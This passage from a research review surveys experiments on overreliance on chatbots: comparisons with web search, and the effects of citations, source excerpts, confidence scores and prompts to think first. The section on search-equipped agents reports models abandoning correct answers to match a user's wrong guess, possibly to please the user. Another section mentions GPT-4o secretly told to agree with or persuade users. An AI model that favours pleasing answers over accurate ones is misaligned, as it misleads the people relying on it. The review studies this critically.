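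The belief that a question was hard for the chatbot had the largest effect, but people rated this difficulty after they had answered. Those who had already found evidence against the chatbot would naturally rate the question as hard for it. The rating may therefore be a result of a successful check rather than the reason for it.

Shaw and Nave also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking, and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test, were less affected by whether the chatbot was right. This is partly because the experiment used puzzles that people can solve by reasoning, such as working out the price of the ball. Reasoning alone can't answer a factual question such as which animal first recognised itself in a mirror.

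### What carries over to daily life

The share of wrong answers that people accept in an experiment is a poor guide to how many errors they accept at home, where probably far fewer than half of a chatbot's answers are wrong. People might also accept a larger share of the errors they encounter at home, because rarer errors give them less reason to be suspicious.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones people now get from chatbots. Yazan and colleagues had planned to take their questions from a collection that earlier models could not answer, but current models could answer most of them. Marcoccia and colleagues also found that newer models often answered their film questions correctly. Researchers therefore have to look for unusual weaknesses or write the errors themselves, and they choose errors that sound plausible. The experiments are a hard test of users, but probably a fair one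 for the mistakes good chatbots still make.

The stakes were so small that checking was often a poor use of time. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour plus 10 pence per question. At that hourly rate a minute is worth about 21 pence, so by the checking rule, a participant who skipped a one-minute search acted sensibly. The same person might well spend ten minutes checking a question about her own medicine. Researchers have tested payments of 10 or 20 cents per question, which can show that people respond to stakes, but not what they do when their health or savings are at risk.

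Wharton Executive Education (2026) says Shaw and Nave's findings have "significant implications for anyone managing people". The researchers are more cautious and say that puzzles in a controlled setting may not represent everyday decisions. A manager can usually ask a colleague and come back to a question the next day. She also seldom learns immediately whether an answer was right, and that immediate feedback was part of what helped people in the third experiment.

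Paid participants may be more careful than ordinary users because they know researchers are watching, or less careful because they want to finish. In Yazan and colleagues' study, most people left when they learned they had to install a browser extension. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. Some of the people removed were probably clicking through for the money, but others may have been using the chatbot as they do at home.

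## Experiments comparing chatbots with search engines

People who research a question with a chatbot usually end up knowing about as much as people who use a search engine. They tend to do worse when the chatbot is wrong, when they explore without a clear goal, and perhaps when they later have to use what they learned. Experiments with planted errors can't show which tool is better, because the researchers decide how often the chatbot is wrong. Trials that compare the two tools mostly let the chatbot answer as it normally would, and randomly assign some people to search instead.

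### Political knowledge

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial with 1,147 people for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Some used a search engine, and others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral. Their ratings on the other two topics showed how much change to expect without research.

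Doing research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost the same amount with either tool. On the researchers' scale, the effect of doing research was 0.26, and using a chatbot added 0.02 (plausible range −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users might have learned anywhere from about a third less to half more than search users. This range is wider than the band Luettgau and colleagues had defined in advance as negligible, so a modest difference is still possible, although they treat the tools as equivalent. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes for both topics, about 10 percent less than search users' 19.8 minutes.

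In a second trial with 1,711 people, the researchers secretly instructed GPT-4o either to agree with users or to persuade them. Neither version changed people's beliefs more than the ordinary one did.

*AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, found a similar pattern in two nationally representative experiments on American crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who looked nothing up, but their learning did not differ substantively from that of people who used Google.

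The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that worries about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. That conclusion is reasonable for long-running issues, which training data covers extensively. The models in the British trial couldn't search the web, so questions about the previous week's news would have been a harder test.

### How deep the learning goes

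In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Melumad and Yun report seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants who learned about a topic from a language model's summary developed shallower knowledge than those who used web search, even when both groups got the same core facts.

In one of their tests, participants wrote advice after doing their research. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people rated this advice without knowing how the writers had researched it. They rated advice from people who had used a language model as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

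Yun's explanation, quoted by his university, NMSU, is that search makes people ask questions, compare sources and combine what they find, while a language model replaces that work with one summary. Two earlier experiments described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned* fit this explanation. In one, people who researched online with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people who used a search engine, but the search engine users seemed to engage with the subject in more depth. In the other, undergraduates who used ChatGPT felt more engaged than those who used traditional study methods but scored lower on a test.

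*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), a trial with a newer model, found no such loss. In the trial, 194 people used either GPT-5 mini or a search engine to research a debated topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They listed arguments for and against before and after their research, and explained their own position.

| | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
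| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Quality of reasoning (0 to 4) | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| Minutes spent with the tool | 8.0 | 5.5 |

The study was too small to rule out modest differences. The data are compatible with chatbot users having anywhere from about 0.4 fewer to 0.8 more new arguments than search engine users. Participants probably knew many of the arguments already, which left less room for either tool to help. Yu and colleagues suggest that chatbot users may have taken longer because they found the conversation engaging or had to read long replies.

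The two sets of results are compatible if chatbots convey the points of a debate well but leave people less able to apply what they have read. Someone can list three arguments about school uniforms straight after reading them, but giving advice that another person would want to follow takes more understanding. According to infoDOCKET's summary, search may be better for learning how to do something.

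Few experiments test people again later. *Althea* (2026) reports one that did, in which 961 people judged whether claims were true. Two groups used different versions of Althea, a chatbot for checking claims, and a third searched on its own. The chatbot groups led at first in both accuracy and confidence, but the people who had searched for themselves were well ahead at a follow-up.

| Group | Returned for the follow-up | Correct at the follow-up |
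|---|---|---|
| Control | 67.3% | 49.3% |
| Chatbot, summary version | 70.6% | 57.5% |
| Chatbot, exploratory version | 74.5% | 58.3% |
| Own search | 45.8% | 77.1% |

More than half of the people in the search group never came back, and those who did may have been the most diligent. If everyone who dropped out of the search and chatbot groups had come back and scored 49.3 percent, the same as the control group, the search group's average would be 62 percent and the chatbot groups' 55 to 56 percent. The search group's lead would shrink from about 19 points to 6 or 7. Searching probably did help people remember or judge better, but by less than the table shows.

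MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* describes a similar trade-off. People were better at spotting misinformation with a chatbot's help, but regular use didn't necessarily teach them the skill and may have made them worse at it on their own.

### Choosing between two cars

Search can also lead to better decisions when a model makes a mistake. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 Americans to choose delivery vehicles. For each of five pairs of cars, participants had to find the one with more cargo space relative to its length. They used either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered from its training data.

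The first four pairs were routine. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task specified cargo space with the back seats down, but the model tended to give the 4Runner's figure with the seats up, which made the car with the most cargo space appear to have the least.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per decision | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Correct on routine pairs | 92% | 95% |
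| Correct on the 4Runner pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

People rated the two tools as equally reliable, even though many had just received a wrong answer from the model. None of those who saw the wrong figure asked about it again.

Whether people chose the right car depended on how they had questioned the model. Of the 51 people with the language model, 30 asked a single question about the last pair, and 23 of them got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. Most of the 23 had pasted in the task's instructions, while the other seven had reworded them, got a right answer and chose correctly. Another 11 people asked four or more questions, and all of them got correct figures and chose the right car. Splitting a question into parts seems to have protected people from an error that they didn't notice when it appeared in a finished comparison.

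The 4Runner error belongs to a model from 2023, and a current chatbot would probably look up the figures. But the result is still useful for working out how rare errors must be before a chatbot is worth using. Let *h* be the share of questions on which the model tends to err. The language model's users were 3 points more accurate on routine questions and 46 points less accurate on the hard one, so they would be more accurate overall only if

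3(1 − *h*) > 46*h*, or *h* < 0.06.

The limit of about 6 percent may be too high, because the 3-point advantage could be due to chance. If it is, the language model would never be more accurate than the search engine, and its only benefit would be saving time. If the model erred on 2 percent of questions, its users would make one extra wrong decision in about 109 and save more than three hours over those decisions. Whether the time saved justifies the extra error depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

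### Exploring without a target

Chat can also be a poor way to explore, even when everything it returns is real. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to search a catalogue of several thousand local events for the one they would most like to attend. Everyone searched the same catalogue, but some had ordinary menus and a keyword search box, some had only a chatbot, and some had both.

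To measure how much people wanted to attend the event they had picked, the researchers had them choose between a ticket and various sums of money up to $50. One participant in 20 received the ticket or money they chose, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

| | Menus | Chat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
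| Satisfaction with the event (out of 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Event types searched (out of 3) | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |

The difference in value between chat and menus could be due to chance, but chat was clearly worse than having both. Chat did the most harm to the third of participants who said they had no particular event in mind. They valued their choice about $16 less with chat than with menus, while people looking for a specific artist or team did equally well with either. However, participants described their aims after searching, so a frustrating search may have affected their answers.

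Menus show people what a catalogue contains. Participants without menus asked for what they guessed was there, and one looked for food events in a catalogue that had only music, sports, and arts and theatre. Chat users also spent an estimated 37 percent of their time typing and waiting, compared with 3 percent for menu users. They were more likely to pick one of the first ten events they saw, although events were ranked by how closely they matched the user's words, which is a weak indication of quality when the request is "something fun".

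Changing the version of OpenAI's model made no measurable difference. This is only limited evidence that a better model wouldn't help, because the model only wrote the text that accompanied the results. A stronger system that planned its own searches, or asked what kind of evening the person wanted, might do better. But people can have trouble knowing what to ask for with ordinary questions too. Someone who has just received a diagnosis may not know which treatments exist, and may find one on a page of search results that she would not have thought to ask about.

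### What the user tells the chatbot

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* compared 34 students who used a language model with 34 in a control group. Students with the model found the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for the control group. On one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3 percent of the students with the model were right and nobody in the control group was. Even a good model may give a poor answer, however, if the user leaves out something important.

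Unlike medical students, patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so the woman with the sore back might not think to mention her ulcer. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Zada and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT-4 incomplete, open-ended descriptions like those patients might type when trying to diagnose themselves. Both expert and non-expert judges considered the answer correct in only 31 percent of 94 cases. The study didn't follow any patients, and the model is old, so the figure doesn't show how often people misdiagnose themselves today. But the contrast with the students' results suggests that a model's score on complete cases is a poor guide to how well it serves the public.

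Users can also make a model's answers less accurate by suggesting a wrong one. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that search for evidence before they answer. The researchers gave each model equal sets of pages supporting a right and a wrong answer, and sometimes added a user's guess to the question. A wrong guess lowered accuracy by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied greatly between models. Most of the drop came from models switching to the wrong answer, and little came from models becoming less certain.

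Two versions of GPT-5.6 seemed to go wrong when retrieving pages, a Qwen model when choosing which pages to open, and several others after reading the evidence. A correct guess from the user usually helped. The models may have searched for support for the guess, treated the user as reliable, or favored answers that would please the user, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Under any of them, a leading question is risky, much as it is in a search engine.

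### Range of views

People's own opinions can shape their questions in the same way. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research a controversial subject, such as government-funded health care, and write a short essay about it. They used a search engine or one of two GPT-4 chatbots, one with references and one without. All three drew on the same 47 documents: 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral.

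For each person, the researchers took the share of queries that favoured the person's existing opinion and subtracted the share that went against it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15.0 with the plain chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave references. Chatbot users asked about three and a half questions each, so this amounts to roughly one extra one-sided question for every two people. Some of the gap may be due to how people phrase queries, because a few keywords typed into a search engine are more likely to look neutral than a full sentence.

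The one-sided questions had no visible effect on what people wrote. In all three groups, the share of sentences supporting the writer's earlier opinion was about 35 percentage points higher than the share opposing it, and people's stated opinions hardly changed. Sharma, Liao and Xiao suggest that the chatbots still gave fairly balanced information because the documents were balanced.

But the groups reacted differently when they read two new articles afterwards, one on each side. On a five-point scale, search users agreed with the article on their own side 0.8 points more than with the other article, while the gap for chatbot users was 1.8 to 1.9 points. This is the more worrying result because it may affect how people treat what they read next. However, the study was small and measured this only once.

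In Yu and colleagues' 2026 trial, about two-thirds of people in each group kept exactly the same opinion. The shares whose opinion became stronger were also similar, at 16.3 percent with the chatbot and 17.7 percent with search. These results are reassuring about familiar debates, where a chatbot can easily set out both sides. We can learn less from the trial about new or obscure controversies, which may have few good sources.

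None of these experiments counted how many opposing sources people read. The best indirect evidence is that AI answers link to fewer pages than a list of search results does, and that people open few of them. *A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) also found that ChatGPT users relied significantly less on primary web sources than Google users did on practical tasks. A chatbot user may therefore see as many arguments as a search user, but mostly in the chatbot's words, which makes it harder to judge who holds each view and how well they defend it.

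### Compared with what?

Whether a chatbot helps depends on what its user would have done otherwise. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, compares this to a drug trial, in which a new medicine may beat a placebo but not the existing treatment. He concludes that, on questions of public knowledge, chatbots look beneficial compared with no information and may be about as good as people's own searches. Results are mixed when chatbots are compared with expert-written material, such as World Health Organization reports, and chatbots sometimes do worse.

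In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) found differences like these within a single experiment. They asked 917 people questions about short videos, with or without an assistant built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Among people who watched the part containing the answer, those with a helpful assistant were only 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate than those without one. Among people who didn't watch it, the difference was 27 to 35 points.

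Participants chose whether to watch, so these comparisons are less reliable than randomized ones. Still, it makes sense that the assistant was most helpful to people who had done the least themselves. When the researchers made it give false answers, those people were also the most vulnerable, and only about a fifth of their answers were correct.

The follow-up in *Althea* gives a rough idea of how much the alternative matters. The chatbot groups scored 8.6 points more than the control group on average and 19.2 points less than the group that searched. Suppose a share *s* of chatbot users would otherwise have searched for themselves, and the rest would have done no better than the control group. Chatbots would then raise average accuracy if

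8.6(1 − *s*) > 19.2*s*, or *s* < 0.31.

Adjusting for people who dropped out, as before, raises the limit to about one-half. Either way, the same chatbot could make the public better informed if people mostly used it when they would otherwise not have looked for information, and worse informed if they mostly used it in place of careful searching.

Trials probably overstate how carefully people search without a chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues' search group spent about 20 minutes on two political topics because the researchers had asked them to, and Sharma, Liao and Xiao required at least three queries. At home, many people would read only a headline or not look the topic up at all. Others would immediately open a good official page, and a chatbot could be worse for them.

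Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with search results that had no AI answers, but they note that most search engines now include such answers. Part of the advantage these trials measured for search therefore now depends on users scrolling past the AI answer at the top.

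## Experiments with citations, confidence labels and prompts to check

Adding links to a chatbot's answer tends to make people trust it more, even when the links are broken or have nothing to do with the question. Links to good sources can also help people reject wrong answers, but the effect is modest and most people never open the links. Researchers have also tested excerpts from sources, confidence scores and steps that make users think before they see the answer.

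One change can affect trust, checking and reliance differently. If the woman with the sore back sees three links below "usually fine", she may trust the answer more, open none of the links and take the tablet despite her ulcer. A survey of her trust would suggest the links worked, while a count of her clicks would show no effect.

### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers' software added zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a web search for pages related to the answer, while others got random links from other people's questions. The software searched for the related pages only after ChatGPT had written the answer, so they weren't its sources.

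Citations raised trust, but five citations raised it no more than one did, and random citations raised it less than related ones. People checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10 percent. A check meant only holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address.

People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues think this is because people check when they are already suspicious, but seeing an irrelevant address in a citation could also have made them suspicious. Answers with random citations averaged 7.55 for trust when people checked them, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations. A glance at the address may have been enough to cancel the trust that citations added, though people checked few of these answers.

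Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 Americans. Participants read responses to nine queries, such as whether more gun control leads to less crime. The text came from Google's AI Overviews and was the same for everyone, so any difference in trust came from the presentation. People trusted the text less when they believed AI had written it than when it looked like an ordinary search result. Adding references raised their trust and their willingness to share the answer, and invalid references raised both as much as valid ones did.

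That last result differs from Ding and colleagues' finding that random links did worse. A likely reason is that an invented link can look right for the topic, while a random link, taken from someone else's question about another topic, immediately looks wrong. If so, people notice when an address doesn't match the topic but not when the page doesn't exist, which they could discover only by clicking.

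References also led people to click more and spend longer on the answer. But more clicking doesn't necessarily mean more checking, because the people who trusted the AI more also clicked more, while spending less time on the content. Li and Aral didn't vary whether the answers were right, so their results can't show whether references improved people's judgment. The effect on trust was clear for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six subjects, which included vaccines and health care.

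Information with no bearing on accuracy can also change trust. Li and Aral told some participants that a certain percentage of users had found an answer helpful, but chose the percentage at random. Participants trusted answers less when the percentage was low than when it was high.

### Sources, explanations and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how links affect people's reliance on a chatbot's answers. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The chatbot was wrong on half of them. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both.

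| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When an answer came without an explanation or sources, people accepted it more often if it was wrong than if it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but comparing the rows is still useful. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

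Sources helped less when the answer already had an explanation, as chatbot answers nearly always do. Adding sources to explained answers made people about 6 points less likely to accept wrong ones and about 2 points more likely to accept right ones.

A chatbot could go further and leave out the explanation, since people rejected the most wrong answers when they saw only sources. But they also rejected more right ones. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, people with both features make more correct decisions than people with sources alone when

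6.5*p* > 8.7(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.57.

Current chatbots are right far more often than that on most questions, so removing explanations would make most users slightly less accurate. Removing them could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Participants opened a source on 26 percent of the questions that came with sources, and they did so no more often when the answer was wrong. Most of them (189 of 308) never opened one, and 45 did every time. Those who opened a source spent about a minute longer on the question and rejected 37 percent of wrong answers, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. They still accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers, even though Kim and colleagues had made sure that the pages were real and relevant, and the links that chatbots give in daily use are often worse.

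Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Those participants opened sources 64 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent in the experiment. The tasks differed, but the gap suggests that people check much more when a researcher is present, so interview studies may overestimate how carefully people check in everyday use.

Contradictions in the text also helped people catch errors. Three of the 12 wrong explanations included details that contradicted the answer. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 70 percent of these answers, compared with 83 percent of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions, which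 would help most with long answers. This would not help with wrong answers that are consistent throughout.

### Bringing the evidence onto the page

Chatbots already present their sources in many ways. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, by Ouyang and Narechania, describes five choices that a designer makes:

- where on the screen the references go, such as in the text, a sidebar or a footer
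- whether they come before, within or after the answer
- what holds them, such as a button, a card or a drop-down list
- what they show, such as a number, an icon, a title or a web address
- what the user can do with them, such as click, hover or highlight

In mid-2025, all nine chatbots in the study placed references in the text, six also used a sidebar, and seven let users preview a reference by hovering over it. The study can't identify the best layout, because the low hover and click rates described earlier came from only 12 students and the chatbots differed in the number and quality of their references. But people didn't check often with any of the layouts in use at the time.

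In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on each of eight claims or do more research. Participants could open each of the two documents behind a verdict with one click, without leaving the page. About 64 percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

People checked far more here than they did with Kim and colleagues' links. Convenience probably explains much of the difference, but the task was also to evaluate an AI fact-checker, which invites scrutiny. People used 73 percent of the right verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents helped.

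Written explanations reduced the use of evidence here too. Among people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who also got an explanation. Yet the explanations didn't make people more likely to use wrong verdicts. Some participants compared the explanation with the documents and noticed where the AI had misread one.

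The researchers had hidden source names so that people's opinions of particular publishers would not affect the results. Participants complained about this, and some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. A display that shows what a page says but not who published it leaves out information users need to decide which sources to trust.

#### Excerpts beside the claim

Many of the users Warren and colleagues interviewed for their study of chatbot indicators wanted a short excerpt next to each claim. The best evidence on this design comes from *To Believe or Not To Believe*, in which researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 162 people to check AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and the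 third had an AI-written explanation.

The published averages are enough to estimate how many right and wrong answers each group accepted. If *r* is the share of right answers accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones, then total acceptance is *A* = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*, and the share of correct judgments is *C* = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*). Subtracting one from the other gives

*w* = (*A* − *C* + 0.3) / 0.6.

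| | Full article | Excerpts | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The three groups made correct judgments about equally often, and the differences could be due to chance. But people with the AI explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as the other groups. They also had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, although they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the excerpts.

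The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Participants read that "a different AI" would check each answer, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer, right or wrong. An AI told to look for mistakes might have done better. The design also favored excerpts, because the researchers left out the results for articles on which people hadn't opened most of the excerpts. The experiment therefore shows how well excerpts work for people who read them, but it doesn't measure how many people would read them.

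Excerpts made people a little too sceptical, perhaps because people rejected an answer when the excerpt didn't show whether it was right. Excerpts also seemed to work less well than the full article when the answer was a list or summary, since the relevant facts might be scattered through the text. Software that picks passages because they resemble the answer will also tend to pick ones that support it. The woman who takes sertraline might see an accurate excerpt saying that occasional ibuprofen is usually fine, but miss the warning about ulcers two paragraphs further down.

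The effort of checking may explain why only some explanations help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task oneself. An excerpt makes the answer easier to check, while a fluent argument for it adds reading without giving the reader anything independent to compare it with.

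### Confidence scores and labels

A confidence indicator could help people decide which answers to check, if it were accurate and they understood it. Warren and colleagues tested several indicators on 5,151 American AI users in June 2025. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot correctly or incorrectly answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

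Some screenshots showed confidence as a "high" or "low" label, a more prominent bubble with the same message, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others had source icons, with or without a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". A control group saw only the answer.

Researchers randomly assigned high- or low-confidence indicators to answers, and people rated the answers' accuracy on a five-point scale. Answers with a high-confidence indicator averaged 3.77 and those with a low one averaged 3.62. In the same groups, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The indicator therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, but both effects were small. Ratings with an indicator were often no different from those without one.

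Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again about their trust and overall impression. The type of indicator no longer made a difference, which is unsurprising because people who already know whether an answer is right don't need a clue. Chatbot users are seldom told this, so the first set of ratings is closer to daily life. The bigger limitation is that participants only rated a picture. They had no links to open and no decision to make, so the experiment can't show whether indicators affect how people check answers or rely on them.

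Trust fell especially far when a chatbot expressed high confidence in an answer that turned out to be wrong. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots should err on the side of low confidence. But if a chatbot expresses doubt about most of its right answers, users will either reject too many of them or learn to ignore the warning.

There is better evidence that confidence scores affect decisions. In *Show me the evidence*, people used the AI's verdict on 63 percent of claims when its confidence score was above 50 percent, and on 47 percent when the score was lower. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high-confidence verdicts were right no more often than low-confidence ones, so in this experiment the scores were no guide to whether the AI was right.

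#### One score, many scores or shaded words

A single score for a whole answer also does not show which part is doubtful. In the experiment with medical questions mentioned earlier, Villavicencio and colleagues tested three levels of detail. One group saw a single bar for the whole answer. A second saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw uncertain words shaded in red. The control group saw no scores.

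| | No scores | One score | Diagram | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Final answers correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Opened a link | 56% | no clear change | 32% | no clear change |
| Searched the web | 34% | no clear change | 25% | no clear change |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Shading words to convey doubt made people agree with the chatbot more often, apparently whether it was right or wrong. The paper gives no firm reason for this, but when most words in an answer are unshaded, readers may assume they can trust those words.

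People shown the diagram did much less checking outside the chatbot. One participant didn't verify anything because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". But the checks they did make were better directed. They searched the web on 34 percent of the questions the chatbot got wrong and 16 percent of those it got right. People with no scores showed no reliable difference in how often they searched when the chatbot was right or wrong. The diagram may have spared people some needless searches, but they still accepted as many wrong answers as the control group.

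The scores themselves were probably a weak point. The bar and the diagram used the chatbot's own estimates of its uncertainty, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept overconfident scores because current methods often produce them. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the scores a company could easily add today, though more accurate scores might help more.

In other experiments, highlighting made people more cautious in general. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more right answers. Li and Aral found that coloured highlighting lowered trust even when it marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones. People also clicked less and spent less time on the answer, which suggests that they discounted it instead of checking it.

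Wording may matter as much as colour. In a 2024 experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues summarise, Kim, Liao and others found that people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement that there was uncertainty reduced reliance less. The experiment is now old, but its result suggests that two statements of the same doubt may have different effects.

### Making people think first

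Designers can also slow users down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They had people make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for the recommendation, or ask for it.

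These steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. That is a serious problem for a commercial product whose users can switch to a rival in seconds. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most research on overreliance has used multiple-choice decisions with a correct answer. It is less clear what a user should commit to before asking for a letter or a summary of a debate.

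Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three ways of making people think first did not reduce the AI's influence, particularly among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking. If these people also tend to accept answers without much thought, they need the help most. In another experiment, showing people part of an AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers, but showing them all of it worked better. Holding information back can therefore make it harder for people to find the mistake.

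Making people ask for the AI's answer may achieve little on its own. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments with film questions, people rarely said "I don't know", whether they had to request the AI's answer or saw it automatically. Answering the question themselves before seeing the AI's answer should help people most when they know something about the subject. The woman with the sore back could guess whether the two drugs are safe together, but unless guessing reminded her of her ulcer, she would have little to compare with the AI's answer.

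Delays also take as much time on trivial questions as on serious ones. If someone asks a chatbot 30 questions a day, a 20-second wait before each answer adds up to ten minutes, and perhaps only one or two of the answers are worth checking. By the checking rule, it would make more sense to reserve delays for questions about medicines, money or the law, where an error could do serious harm. The chatbot would then have to recognise those questions reliably, and users would have to accept the delay when they are most anxious for an answer.

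### A change to ChatGPT's links

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, so evidence from a product in daily use is valuable. On 7 May 2026, ChatGPT began to show more prominent links to brands in its answers. The trade publication Search Engine Roundtable reports figures that the web analytics company Similarweb posted on X. Visits from ChatGPT to other websites rose by about 150 percent from the week before the change to the week after. People also viewed 24 percent more pages per visit and stayed 11 percent longer.

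A rise this large within a week suggests that how rarely people click depends heavily on how the links look. But about 60 percent of the visits after the change went to brands' homepages, where a person who clicked a drug company's name, for example, would still have to find the leaflet.

As a rough calculation, suppose ChatGPT sent 100 visits to other websites in the week before the change and 250 in the week after. About 150 of the 250 would have gone to homepages and 100 to other pages. Shi and colleagues found that about a quarter of ChatGPT's earlier referrals led to homepages. If that was still true just before the change, visits to other pages would have risen by a third, from 75 to 100. That is a substantial increase, but much smaller than the 150 percent rise in total visits, and some of the visits to other pages would have been to shop pages.

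The longer visits are weak evidence of careful reading. People spent about 10 percent less time on each page, because the number of pages rose faster than the time. That would fit with many people clicking through a homepage to find something. Similarweb compared only two weeks and had no group of users without the new links, so other events may have contributed to the rise.

### Comparing the designs

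Whether a design is worth using depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose it cuts the share of wrong answers that people accept by *x* but also cuts the share of right answers they accept by *y*. If accepting a wrong answer costs *L*, rejecting a right one costs *M*, and a share *p* of answers are right, the design reduces the total loss when

(1 − *p*)*xL* > *pyM*.

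With CSIRO's excerpts, people accepted both right and wrong answers less often than with the full article, by about 7 percentage points in each case. If a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, and we ignore the time the excerpts save, they would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a question about mixing medicines, but not of one about a film's release date.

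The table gives changes in percentage points where the experiments measured them. It leaves out designs tested only for their effect on trust or clicks.

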